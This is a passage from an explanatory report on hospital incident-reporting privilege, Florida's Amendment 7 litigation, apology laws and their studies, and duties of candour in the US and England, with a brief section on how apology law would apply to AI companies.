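Peer review can be too harsh. Scheutzow describes Timothy Patrick, a doctor in Astoria, Oregon, who turned down a partnership in a local clinic and set up a competing practice. Most doctors at the town's only hospital belonged to the clinic, and they moved to end Patrick's right to work there. A jury awarded Patrick $650,000, which the court tripled. A federal appeals court overturned the award on legal grounds, although it found substantial evidence that the clinic's partners had used peer review to hurt a competitor. In 1988 the US Supreme Court sided with Patrick.

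### How the 2005 Act protects a report

The state laws mostly covered a hospital's own committees. Following the Institute of Medicine's recommendations, Congress created a broader protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act was meant to let hospitals pool what they learned by sending reports to outside bodies called patient safety organizations, with a federal privilege that applies in both state and federal courts.

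*Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (2022), a Florida appeals court decision, describes the process in detail, as does *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), an evaluation by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG).

1. A hospital chooses a patient safety organization and sets up a "patient safety evaluation system", a channel for collecting and analyzing information meant for that organization.
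2. An employee who sees something go wrong, whether with a drug, a device or an AI tool, files a report in that channel.
3. The report becomes "patient safety work product" if the hospital developed it for the organization, actually sends it, and could improve care as a result. The organization's own analyses qualify too, as do records of the hospital's deliberations within the system.
4. Courts and agencies then cannot demand the report or admit it as evidence, and the people who hold it must keep it confidential. There are narrow exceptions. For example, a judge can allow its use in a criminal case after inspecting it privately, if it contains important evidence of a crime that is not available elsewhere.
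5. The organization analyzes the report, often alongside those of other hospitals, and sends back feedback and recommendations.
6. The organization may also forward reports to a federal contractor, which removes identifying details and adds the data to a national network of databases.

The Act does not cover medical records, billing information or other original records, or information that a hospital collects separately from the reporting channel. A hospital therefore cannot hide a patient's chart by sending a copy to its patient safety organization.

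Patient safety organizations may be companies, nonprofits or public bodies, but not health insurers, accreditors or regulators. They receive no federal money for the work. There were 108 in 2023. Of the 74 that answered a government survey, 44 worked with hospitals, and the median one served 47 hospitals. Nearly all 44 offered training and help analyzing adverse events.

Most of the court disputes have been over the exclusion for separate information. State law requires hospitals to write many reports, and a single report can serve both the state and the patient safety organization. Courts then have to decide whether that report is secret. Florida's courts have had to decide this under a state constitution that gives patients a right to see it.

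### Florida's Amendment 7

In November 2004, Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients access to "any records made or received in the course of business" by a hospital or doctor about an adverse medical incident. The definition of an incident includes acts that could have caused injury, so it covers near misses. Patients may also see records of incidents that involved other people. In 2008 the state's highest court ruled that the amendment had eliminated the statutory protection for peer-review records, as Foley & Lardner's *Peer Review Protections After Amendment 7* (2008) reported. Almost every other state kept its protection for such records.

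Hospitals then invoked the federal Act to keep reports secret. The family of a patient, Marie Charles, sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville and asked for its incident reports. The hospital handed over some but withheld others that it had placed in its patient safety evaluation system. An appeals court agreed with the hospital in 2015, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to two in January 2017, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*. The majority held that Florida law already required hospitals to create and keep adverse-incident reports, so those reports existed separately from the patient safety evaluation system and a hospital could not make them secret by storing them there.

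The majority wrote that hospitals "should not be able to unilaterally decide which documents will be discoverable", the public radio station WUSF (2017) reported. The two dissenters thought the court should not have ruled, because the family and the hospital had already settled. Kentucky's highest court had reached a similar conclusion about a Kentucky statute, according to the National Law Review.

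Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) argued in its petition to the US Supreme Court that a state could not override Congress's definition of protected material. The Court declined to hear the case on 2 October 2017 (Baker Donelson, *Peer Review Not Protected*).

Later that month, the Florida Supreme Court rejected another way of keeping reviews secret. A lawyer had sent a malpractice claim to an outside company for medical review in anticipation of a lawsuit, much as companies use lawyers to keep investigations of software failures private. In *Edwards v. Thomas* (2017), the court ordered disclosure of the resulting report. According to Hoffman (2017), in *Florida Supreme Court*, it held that the report was "fact work product", which Amendment 7 opens to patients.

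The *Wiles* case then showed how much protection remained. Jade Wiles went to Tallahassee Memorial in her thirty-ninth week of pregnancy because her baby was moving less. The newborn needed resuscitation and several days of oxygen. Twelve days after the birth, an employee wrote a safety event report. The child was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. The parents sued and asked for the report.

The Florida First District Court of Appeal refused to give the parents the employee's report, for two reasons. First, the hospital had sent the report to its patient safety organization, whereas Southern Baptist had never submitted its reports. Second, when the employee wrote the report, the parents' son was 12 days old and nobody had diagnosed a brain or spinal injury of the kind hospitals must report to the state, so Florida law did not require it.

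The family's lawyers, Newmark, Roberts and Leeder, took the case to the Florida Supreme Court in *Initial Brief of Petitioners*. The American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023) described the dispute as whether a hospital can make a report privileged by sending it to a patient safety organization when state record-keeping rules already required the hospital to create it. Meanwhile, the same appeals court had extended the federal privilege to a report about a hospital visitor who slipped and fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

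### What happened to reporting in Florida

While *Charles* was pending, the American Medical Association repeated a version of the *Bredice* prediction, warning in *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* that hospitals might share less and patient safety might suffer if plaintiffs could obtain these reports. Amendment 7 should have been a good test of the prediction, but nobody seems to have measured well whether it changed how often Florida's hospital staff reported failures or how candidly they reviewed them.

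The reports at issue in *Charles* and *Wiles* both date from after the amendment, so hospital staff had not stopped writing them. This is a little evidence against the strongest form of the prediction, but staff may have written fewer or vaguer reports. Florida law also required staff to report adverse incidents to the hospital's risk manager within three business days, which would have kept some reports coming even if staff felt exposed.

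A proper study would count staff reports and the repairs that followed, in Florida and comparable states, for several years before and after 2004. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the amendment's practical effect was uncertain until the 2008 ruling, and patient safety organizations began operating that year, which gave hospitals a new place to send reports. A drop in ordinary incident reports could mean that staff were afraid, or only that their hospital had moved the reports into the federal system. Researchers would also have to check how detailed a sample of the reports was, because a count wouldn't show whether staff had started writing less frankly.

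### What federal evaluators found

HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of 600 hospitals, of which 79% responded. More than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable. About a quarter of the participating hospitals had difficulty with uncertainty about the legal protections. The hospitals were giving opinions of a service they had chosen, and the survey did not measure whether fewer patients were harmed.

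The 2025 evaluation was harsher, concluding that after 20 years the program's promise "remains unfulfilled" nationally, despite successes in some regions and health systems. The problem is clearest in the national network, which in 2022 received 200,110 event reports from only three patient safety organizations. One organization told HHS OIG that it alone collected 500,000 a year. Contributing is voluntary, the required data format is burdensome, and the resulting analyses are too general to help hospitals much.

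Mistrust was another cause. Some hospitals feared that the department would punish them for events they shared, even though the department and its agencies cannot see identifiable reports in the national network. Others pointed to conflicting rulings by state courts, or to state inspectors who had asked for protected material. A privilege encourages candor only if people expect it to be upheld, and decisions like *Charles* gave hospitals reason to doubt that it would be.

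The evaluation also recorded the opposite complaint from experts at one patient safety advocacy group, who said that hospitals might be reporting events to these organizations solely to hide them from patients and families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. Most of the organizations it interviewed did not accept reports from patients, partly because they were unsure whether the privilege would cover such reports.

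The evidence behind these findings is limited. The evaluators interviewed only five patient safety organizations and four hospitals, did not check everything they were told, and relied on a survey that almost a third of the organizations did not answer. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how hospitals would have performed without the Act. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* reports that by March 2026 the responsible agency had carried out two of the four recommendations, on involving patients and on explaining how the network protects data. The other two, on data technology and on coordination with other safety programs, remained open.

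For a separate study, the inspector general's reviewers asked hospitals what they had done about 299 harm events the reviewers had identified among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals answered for 266. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had failed to record 49% of these events, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. They had definitely recorded the other 94. Among the 48 of those with enough information to trace the response, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the failures to record events to narrow definitions of harm.

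Fear does not seem to explain most of the missing records. Hospitals told a federal inspector that staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the unrecorded cases, and that recording it was not standard practice in 18%. They may have been reluctant to mention fear, but if their answers are roughly right, a stronger privilege would do little to get most of the missing events recorded. Legal duties to report had also worked poorly. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside authorities, and they reported five.

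An earlier study found that hospitals missed a much larger share of harm events, 86%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The 2005 Act was in force throughout the years between the two reports, but so were many other safety programs, and the figures don't separate their effects.

### A formula for the trade-off

Much of the dispute between the learning and accountability positions comes down to two quantities, the share of failures that people report and the share of reports that lead to repairs. A simple formula puts them together:

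**failures fixed = events × share reported × share of reports acted on**

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Hypothetical hospital system | Events | Share reported | Share of reports acted on | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reports | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Secret reports, small fall in action | 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 60 |
| Secret reports, large fall in action | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 40 |

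Reporting doubles in both secret systems, but the third system fixes fewer failures than the open one, so an evaluator who counted only reports would wrongly call it a success. If secrecy doubles the share of failures reported, it leads to more repairs only if the share of reports acted on stays above half its old level, which here means above 25%. Hospitals might act on a smaller share because patients, journalists and regulators can no longer see what has been left unrepaired. But the share need not fall, because someone inside the hospital can have the authority to insist on repairs. The French M&M conferences led to many repairs.

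According to the inspector general's figures, real hospitals definitely recorded about 35% of harm events and made changes after about 23% of the recorded events that evaluators could assess. That implies that about 80 of every 1,000 harm events led to a change, or nearly 120 if hospitals also recorded every event for which this was unclear. The estimate is crude because the 23% comes from only 48 events, some of the harm was not preventable, and hospitals found most of the recorded events through chart reviews or patient monitoring instead of staff reports. Still, it suggests that hospitals could gain as much from acting on the failures they know about as from learning of more.

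The formula leaves out several things. It counts a misplaced form and a fatal overdose as one failure each. It also assumes that a report helps only the hospital that wrote it, although patient safety organizations exist so that one hospital's report can prevent harm at others. If that sharing worked well, it could justify secrecy even where the original hospital did little with the report. Openness might also prevent some events, if the prospect of exposure makes hospitals more careful.

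The formula also leaves out whether patients are told what happened. The second hospital system in the table could fix all 60 failures without telling any of the people those failures harmed what went wrong.

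## Apology laws

Doctors have long had a legal reason not to tell patients about failures, because a patient's lawyer could repeat their words to a jury. Most US states have tried to remove that risk with apology laws, which prevent some or all of an apology from being used as evidence of fault. Legislators expected doctors to apologize more and patients to sue less. The evidence on lawsuits is mixed, and researchers have barely studied whether patients learn more about what happened to them.

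### How an apology becomes evidence

Under ordinary rules of evidence, a plaintiff can usually tell the jury what the defendant admitted. Zisk's *A Physician's Apology* describes a Utah patient whose doctor recommended replacing a toe joint without first trying milder treatments. The operation failed, and the patient was permanently disabled after several more. The doctor told the patient, "I jumped the gun," and said they should not have done the surgery. The trial judge kept these statements from the jury, but in 2007 an appeals court ruled that the jury should hear them because they showed how the doctor, as a medical expert, viewed their own conduct.

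Courts in Utah and Vermont have said that a doctor's admission of a mistake cannot prove negligence by itself. In a case against Georgetown University, however, a doctor's admission of performing the "wrong operation" was enough to establish a basic case of negligence. Insurers, hospital administrators and defense lawyers have therefore routinely told doctors not to disclose mistakes.

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 because of a traffic death. A driver had killed the daughter of a former state senator and never apologized. The senator later learned that the driver had wanted to, but feared that the apology would come up in a lawsuit. By 2026, 39 states, Guam and the District of Columbia had laws covering doctors' apologies or expressions of sympathy, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in KevinMD's *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice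 lawsuits* (2026).

### Which words the laws protect

Most apology laws are partial, which means they protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Full apology laws protect both. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2018) counts five states with full laws, although other researchers have counted as many as eight.

Suppose a doctor had told the woman in the Mayo Clinic's colonoscopy case, "I'm so sorry you are going through this; we told you to come back in three years when you needed to be seen at once, and that was our mistake." The table shows which parts of this her lawyer could probably repeat in court under Virginia's partial law and Georgia's full law.

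| The doctor's words | Partial law (Virginia) | Full law (Georgia) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry you are going through this" | Protected | Protected |
| "we told you to come back in three years when you needed to be seen at once" | Probably not protected, since this describes the failure instead of expressing sympathy | Protected if the court treats it as part of the admission |
| "that was our mistake" | Not protected | Protected |

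Utah's statute falls in between. It covers a description of the sequence of events, but a Utah appeals court held in 2014 that it does not cover admissions of fault. Like the peer-review privilege, these laws do not keep the underlying facts from the woman's lawyer.

Doctors may not know which kind of law they have, because it can be hard to predict how courts will interpret it. McMichael describes an Ohio surgeon who told a dead patient's family that he had nicked an artery and took full responsibility. In 2011 an appeals court decided that Ohio's law did not protect the admission. Six years later the state's highest court ruled that the same law did protect such admissions.

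Ontario's Apology Act of 2009 is simpler and covers apologies in any field, whether or not they admit fault. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), the Canadian law firm BLG describes such laws as a way to encourage apologies and settle disputes without litigation, but notes that newer research casts doubt on whether they reduce lawsuits.

### More lawsuits against doctors who do not operate

That research is McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi's *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2019). It uses eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer that covered about 90% of US doctors in one specialty, roughly 9,000 people. The researchers agreed not to name the insurer or the specialty. The records include claims that ended without payment, which were more than half the total.

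According to a 2016 draft of the study, 13 states had apology laws by 2004 and 24 more passed them by 2011. Because the laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare changes in claims in states where a law took effect with changes in other states over the same years. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but another change in a state at about the same time as its law could still distort the result.

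The authors estimated the effects separately for doctors in the specialty who performed surgery and those who only saw patients in an office. Newswise published a summary from Vanderbilt University.

| Effect of an apology law | Surgeons | Non-surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | No substantial change | No substantial change |
| Likelihood that a claim becomes a lawsuit | No substantial change | 46% higher |
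| Average payment | No substantial change | More than doubled |

McMichael and colleagues attribute the difference to what patients already know. A patient who finds that a surgeon left a sponge inside them knows that someone made an error, but a patient whose illness gets worse may not know whether the doctor overlooked a symptom or the disease progressed. An apology can reveal the error, and the patient can then look for other evidence, even though they cannot use the apology in court.

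An invented example shows how the same law could lower a doctor's costs in one case and raise them in another. Assume each lawsuit costs $200,000. If an error is obvious, 40% of patients might sue without an apology and 30% with one, so apologizing cuts the expected cost from $80,000 to $60,000. If the error is hidden, perhaps 5% would sue without an apology and 25% with one, so apologizing raises the expected cost from $10,000 to $50,000. An apology law may weaken the patient's case, but the patient may still learn of a hidden error from the apology and sue.

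The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The insurer's records do not show which doctors apologized, and office medicine differs from surgery in other ways. The analysis also focused on partial laws. A doctor relying on one may express sympathy but refuse to explain, which could anger a patient enough to sue. Hidden errors explain the larger payments somewhat better than anger does, since anger alone would not necessarily make a claim worth more. In Commins's *Apology Not Accepted* (2019), McMichael suggests that when an apology confirms patients' suspicions, they find better evidence and hold out for larger settlements.

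### Earlier findings of faster settlements

The economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu had earlier reached more favorable conclusions in *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011). They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal register that Scheutzow used to study hospital discipline, which also records malpractice payments made on behalf of individual practitioners. They analyzed about 225,000 payments and compared states with and without apology laws, before and after the laws took effect.

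The number of paid claims initially rose by 14–15%, and total payments by 20–27%. The laws may have backfired, but faster settlement would also increase the count because the register lists a claim only after someone has paid it. Suppose that patients injured in 2006 will eventually win 100 payments, and that 50 of these would arrive by 2009 without an apology law. If a law sped up settlement so that 60 arrived by then, the register would show a 20% increase even though the final total was still 100.

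Ho and Liu tested this by looking at older cases, most of which had had time to settle. In the four states that passed a law before 2002, the increase disappeared for the oldest cases. Paid claims for minor injuries, which usually settle quickly, fell by 16–18%. Claims for the most severe injuries settled faster, and payments for them fell by more than $55,000 on average. In *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu estimated that the laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8%. The reductions were largest in obstetrics and anesthesia.

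However, Ho and Liu found almost no significant change in malpractice insurance premiums, which should eventually fall if claims become cheaper. They suggested that regulation and inertia might have kept premiums from adjusting.

The two sets of studies have different results partly because they used different records. The register Ho and Liu used left out claims that ended without payment and payments that a hospital made in its own name. It therefore would not clearly show whether patients who would once have settled informally had begun filing lawsuits. McMichael and colleagues used an insurer's records, which would show this shift, and it was one of their main findings.

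The studies also measured different outcomes among different doctors. Ho and Liu examined how quickly claims settled and how much they cost across all of medicine, as well as dentistry, while the insurer study covered one specialty. Both results could be correct, because payments could rise for office doctors in that specialty while the national average fell.

Most states passed their apology laws in the 2000s, and paid claims took almost four years on average to settle. Ho and Liu's data ended around 2009, so for many states their data mainly covered claims that settled quickly under the new law. They also combined full and partial laws after a statistical test found no significant difference between the two types.

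The insurer's records include every claim, which makes them better evidence about whether a doctor will be sued. They are weaker evidence about medicine as a whole because nobody outside the study knows which specialty they cover. A later review, *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021), concluded that apology laws had not yet reduced malpractice rates as intended.

### Effects on medical treatment

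If apology laws made doctors feel safer, doctors should practice less defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures done mainly to avoid a lawsuit. McMichael looked for this effect in 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. The laws did not change doctors' choices among drugs, a procedure to open blocked arteries, and bypass surgery. But patients stayed in the hospital longer after a state passed an apology law, which McMichael reads as a sign of more defensive medicine.

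Deaths may also have risen slightly. McMichael estimates an increase of 0.2 percentage points overall and 0.4 points under full laws, against a death rate of 6.8%. These estimates are statistically weak, because chance alone could produce results that large up to one time in ten. The higher estimate also depends on the few states that had full laws.

Childbirth offers another test because doctors may perform cesarean sections partly to protect themselves. In *First, do no harm, second, say sorry?*, DeCicca and Malak (2025) found that partial apology laws increased cesareans, especially among older doctors. A longer summary of their results, based on births from 1995 to 2012, reports no consistent effect from full laws. Partial laws were also associated with fewer preventable pregnancy complications, so some of the additional operations may have helped. Infant mortality did not change significantly.

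Neither study supports the hope that apology laws reduce defensive medicine, but their results differ on which kind of law is worse. The increase in heart-attack deaths came mainly from full laws, while the increase in cesareans came from partial ones. This makes it hard to recommend either kind based on its effects on treatment.

### Experiments on full and partial apologies

The studies of state laws could not observe the apologies themselves, but experiments can vary them. Jennifer Robbennolt, a legal scholar and psychologist, asked people to imagine that someone had injured them and then offered to settle. McMichael reports that those who received an apology thought better of the person who had hurt them and were more likely to accept the offer. In an experiment Robbennolt published in 2003, an apology that accepted responsibility made people more willing to settle, while sympathy alone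 left more of them unsure.

Partial laws therefore protect the kind of apology that seems to work less well. Anna Mastroianni and colleagues, whose critique McMichael cites, argue that sympathy without an explanation can seem insincere and provoke the patient. Injured patients also want to know what happened and why, but most apology laws don't protect that information.

Newer experiments found no benefit from either kind. In *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) took ten accounts of disappointing medical care from Reddit and rewrote them as if the patient were the writer's parent. They added either nothing or one sentence in which the caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to put things right. In one experiment, 395 people rated how likely they would be to sue. In the other, 720 people saw pairs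 of cases and chose the one they would be more likely to sue over.

None of the apologies had a significant overall effect in either experiment. The severity of the physical and emotional harm mattered much more. This is good evidence that adding a sentence of apology to a written account does little, but weaker evidence about a conversation in which a doctor answers questions and offers help. Hospital programs that combine an apology with an investigation and an offer of payment have reported fewer lawsuits.

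Robbennolt's participants were also deciding whether to accept money already offered, which is a different decision from whether to sue. In both sets of experiments, people read about the harm before choosing, so the experiments could not show how many patients would never have suspected an error without the apology.

### Whether fewer lawsuits should be the goal

Legislators promoted apology laws as a way to reduce lawsuits, so researchers have judged them mainly by their effect on lawsuits. By that standard, a doctor who never mentions an error the patient hasn't noticed may do better than one who discloses it.

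If apology laws are meant to promote honesty toward patients, some additional lawsuits could be a sign of success. Suppose the woman in the colonoscopy case had believed that nobody could have found her cancer earlier, and sued only after the clinic apologized. The clinic's liability would have risen because she learned the truth. The larger payments in the insurer study are consistent with more patients discovering real errors, although the study did not determine which claims were justified. But a clumsy apology could also lead a patient to blame a doctor for an outcome that nobody could have prevented.

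Dishonesty can also lead to lawsuits. McMichael cites a study of families who had filed claims after injuries around birth, in which 24% said they sued when they realized that doctors had not been completely honest with them. The same share said they sued because they needed money for care.

Apology laws can also make a patient's case harder to prove. Arbel and Kaplan, in *Tort Reform Through the Back Door*, argue that these laws limit what victims recover and shield the people who injured them. Patients lose evidence if their doctor would have admitted the error anyway, but they learn of the error if their doctor would otherwise have stayed silent. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how many doctors speak only because the law protects them, and none of these studies counted those doctors.

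In interviews reported in *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, most lay participants favored an apology law even though it might make malpractice harder to prove. Some wanted to protect only disclosures made within a set time after the event. A deadline would reward prompt disclosure without protecting an admission that a hospital had delayed for years.

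Zisk argues that doctors should admit mistakes without special protection, because they already have an ethical duty to do so. The American Medical Association adopted that duty in 1981. But Zisk also describes doctors hiding mistakes for decades afterwards, which suggests that the duty alone was not enough.

A better test of apology laws would be to ask harmed patients whether anyone told them about the error, how soon, and whether they understood the explanation. Researchers could check those accounts against medical records from before and after a law took effect. They could still count lawsuits, but should separate justified claims from baseless ones. A law that led to more justified claims and fewer baseless ones would be working even if the total rose.

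### When a company apologizes

An AI developer has less protection than a doctor in most of the United States, because most apology laws cover only health care providers. Ho and Liu counted six states whose laws apply to every industry, including California. California's law protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault, so an admission that is protected in an Ontario court could be evidence in a Californian one. A company also usually apologizes to many people at once, or even to a country, as OpenAI did to Australia. A doctor's apology may reveal a hidden error to one patient, but a company's could reveal it to thousands of users who had no way of discovering it themselves. Those users have more reason to want the apology, but the company's lawyers also have more reason to object to it. McMichael cites Erin O'Hara O'Connor's finding that apologies from organizations tend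 to fail when they come late, arrive in writing or avoid taking responsibility for the wrongdoing. A company with millions of users can hardly avoid writing to them, but it can write promptly, say exactly what it did wrong and offer to repair the damage.

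## Telling patients: legal duties and hospital programs

Apology laws make it safer for doctors to speak to harmed patients but do not require them to. Some accreditation rules and other laws do require disclosure, but these duties have been hard to enforce. Some hospitals have also set up communication-and-resolution programs, in which they investigate harm, explain it to the patient and offer compensation where care fell short. These programs have had better results, but most of the evidence comes from hospitals that volunteered.

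### Three duties to tell the patient

According to *The power and pain of words*, American medicine long endorsed disclosure in theory, but disclosure had little practical support until 2001. That year, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including "unanticipated outcomes". Pennsylvania went further in 2002 with a malpractice law, the Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Act, which requires hospitals to notify patients in writing.

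England's duty of candor took effect in November 2014 for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals (NHS Employers, *Duty of candour review*, 2024). It now covers every provider overseen by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and social care regulator (CQC, *Regulation 20*, 2022).

| | Joint Commission (2001) | Pennsylvania (2002) | England (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
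| Trigger | An outcome that differs significantly from the expected one | A "serious event": a death, or an unanticipated injury that needs further care | An unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or might cause death or severe or moderate harm |
| Deadline | None fixed | Seven days after the event or its discovery | "As soon as reasonably practicable" after the provider becomes aware of it |
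| Required content | An explanation of the outcome | A written disclosure, with little detail on what it must explain | An apology in person, the facts known so far and any further inquiries planned; then a written account, including the results of those inquiries |
| Penalty | A finding that can count against the hospital's accreditation | Up to $1,000 a day | Warning notices, fines, conditions on registration or loss of it, and prosecution |

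The woman in the Mayo Clinic's colonoscopy case would have fared differently under each of these rules. The Joint Commission's wording concerns the outcome, so a hospital could explain that she had invasive cancer without mentioning that staff had mishandled her biopsy result. Pennsylvania's law would have entitled her to a letter within a week of the discovery, but it covers only hospitals and surgical centers, so a doctor's office that gave her the wrong advice might have owed her nothing. In England, the provider would have had to meet her, apologize and later send her the results of the investigation. It would also have had to offer her reasonable support, according to the Care Quality Commission's *Regulations for service providers and managers*.

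The Pennsylvania and English deadlines both depend on the provider recognizing that something went wrong. A duty to tell patients therefore does nothing about the many harm events that hospitals fail to record. The English duty also depends on the opinion of a health professional, who may be a colleague of the person who made the mistake.

### How well the English duty works

The UK government announced a review of the duty in December 2023 and asked for evidence the following spring. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) summarizes the 261 responses. It reports that 23% of respondents said providers comply correctly after an incident. Groups of respondents differed sharply in the share who agreed with each statement below.

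| Statement | Patients and service users | Family members | Health or care professionals | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know and understand the duty | 17% | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| Providers record and categorize incidents correctly | 3% | 7% | 31% | 30% |
| Providers comply correctly after an incident | 4% | 0% | 39% | 31% |
| Providers engage with people meaningfully and compassionately | 4% | 3% | 38% | 33% |

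These figures don't measure compliance rates, because people chose whether to respond, and those whom a hospital had treated badly had more reason to. The groups were small, with 48 patients and 31 family members, while the NHS has roughly 600 million patient contacts a year. Many respondents also confused the provider's duty with a separate professional duty on individual doctors and nurses. The professionals had less reason to exaggerate the failures, so their answers are more telling, and only 39% of them said that providers comply correctly.

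Part of the difficulty is deciding when the duty applies. Respondents asked whether a known but unlikely complication counts as "unexpected", and said colleagues disagreed about what "moderate harm" means. The duty's definitions of harm also differ from those in the NHS system for recording safety events, so staff may have to classify the same injury twice.

Fear was another common explanation. Staff worried that following the duty would mean admitting liability, although English law has stated since 2006 that an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. One family member wrote that "leaders appear to immediately clamp down on any disclosures". Other respondents said that some staff wanted to be open but got no support from senior managers. Even when a provider followed the procedure, the patient might get only an impersonal template letter.

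The penalties are small. The CQC's fixed penalty is £1,250 per breach, and its early cases included these:

- Bradford's hospital trust paid £1,250 in January 2019. It had recorded a baby's death in July 2016 as a notifiable incident, but gave the parents no apology or explanation until October, according to Landmark Chambers' *CQC prosecution for breach of the duty of candour*.
- Royal Cornwall Hospitals paid £16,250 for 13 breaches across seven incidents, as the Care Quality Commission's *Trust fined for failures in complying with Duty of Candour regulation* (2019) reported.
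- University Hospitals Plymouth admitted in court that it had neither disclosed details of a procedure nor apologized after the death of Elsie Woodfield, aged 91. The fine was £1,600, and costs and a surcharge brought the total to £12,565. The Care Quality Commission (2020) called it the first prosecution of its kind.
- West Suffolk's trust paid £2,500 over the death of a patient after childbirth, according to the Care Quality Commission's *West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust fined for failures* (2021).

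The law firm Browne Jacobson noted that the Plymouth magistrate reportedly said the fine could not cover the family's distress. After a death in Doncaster, the family waited from 2018 until early 2021 for a formal apology. The Care Quality Commission said two fixed penalties were the most it could impose in that case.

Such a penalty deters little. Suppose a trust believes that telling a family the truth would raise the chance of a £100,000 claim by five percentage points. The expected cost of candor is then £5,000, four times the fixed penalty, even if the regulator catches every breach. Bad publicity may worry a trust more than the penalty. The CQC can also take away a provider's registration, but it is unlikely to close a hospital for failing to send a family a letter.

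In the call for evidence, 52% of respondents considered the CQC's enforcement inadequate. Some said they had seen almost no sign of it, and a few added that the regulator might be acting without publicizing it. Neither these responses nor the fines show whether patients hear about harm more often than before 2014. To find out, researchers could sample medical records, identify notifiable incidents themselves and check whether anyone told the patient.

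The government has been slow to respond to its own review of the duty of candour. In March 2025 a minister said the final response was still being prepared, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Duty of Candour Review* (2025). As of April 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Duty of candour review* listed no final response.

### A wider duty for public bodies

Parliament has also been considering the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would impose a duty of candor on public authorities in general. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. An independent panel found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

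The House of Commons approved the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over how it would apply to the intelligence services. In *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Lawless (2026) expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but it was still there on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

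The new duty would be owed to public inquiries and coroners, not to the people harmed. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe two stages. Authorities and officials would first have to come forward if they have reason to think that their acts or information are relevant to an investigation. Once the person leading the investigation gives them a direction, they would have to hand over what is relevant, point out what matters most and correct their own errors. Anyone who fails to comply, intending to obstruct the investigation, could go to prison for up to two years. At the second stage, the same penalty could apply to someone who was only reckless about whether they would obstruct it.

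If the woman in the colonoscopy case had been an NHS patient, the Bill would not have required anyone to tell her about the biopsy. But if she had died and a coroner had investigated, it would have required hospital staff to volunteer what they knew. The government also plans to extend the duty to investigations of serious healthcare incidents, including major maternity reviews, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*.

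The Bill applies to individual officials, whereas the existing health duty binds the provider and its registered manager. This could make a nurse more guarded in an early internal review, since a coroner might later ask for the same account, but it would also give the nurse a strong reason not to join a cover-up. Under the Bill, a hospital manager could face prison for obstructing a coroner, while a trust that never told the family would still usually risk a £1,250 penalty.

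### How a communication-and-resolution program works

The English duty requires an apology and an explanation but no offer of money. A patient who needs money for further care may still have to sue. Communication-and-resolution programs deal with both. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published a toolkit for them in 2016, called CANDOR, and hospitals adapt the steps to their own needs. If the colonoscopy clinic had run such a program, it might have gone like this:

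1. **Report.** A doctor sees the new cancer diagnosis, finds the old biopsy result and alerts the program's staff.
2. **Early contact.** Someone meets the patient soon afterwards, says what the clinic knows and does not know, and arranges the care she needs. The clinic may also pause her bills.
3. **Investigation.** Reviewers ask whether her care met the accepted standard and, if not, how much harm the failure caused. They also look for faults in the system, such as the separation of colonoscopy and pathology reports.
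4. **Explanation.** The clinic tells her what the investigation found and what it will change.
5. **Apology.** Since the clinic gave her the wrong advice, it accepts responsibility. If her care had been sound, it would express sympathy and explain why it did not consider the outcome an error.
6. **Offer or defense.** The clinic offers compensation for the harm that the delay caused, but not for the cancer itself. Where reviewers find that care was reasonable, a hospital explains this and defends itself if the patient sues.

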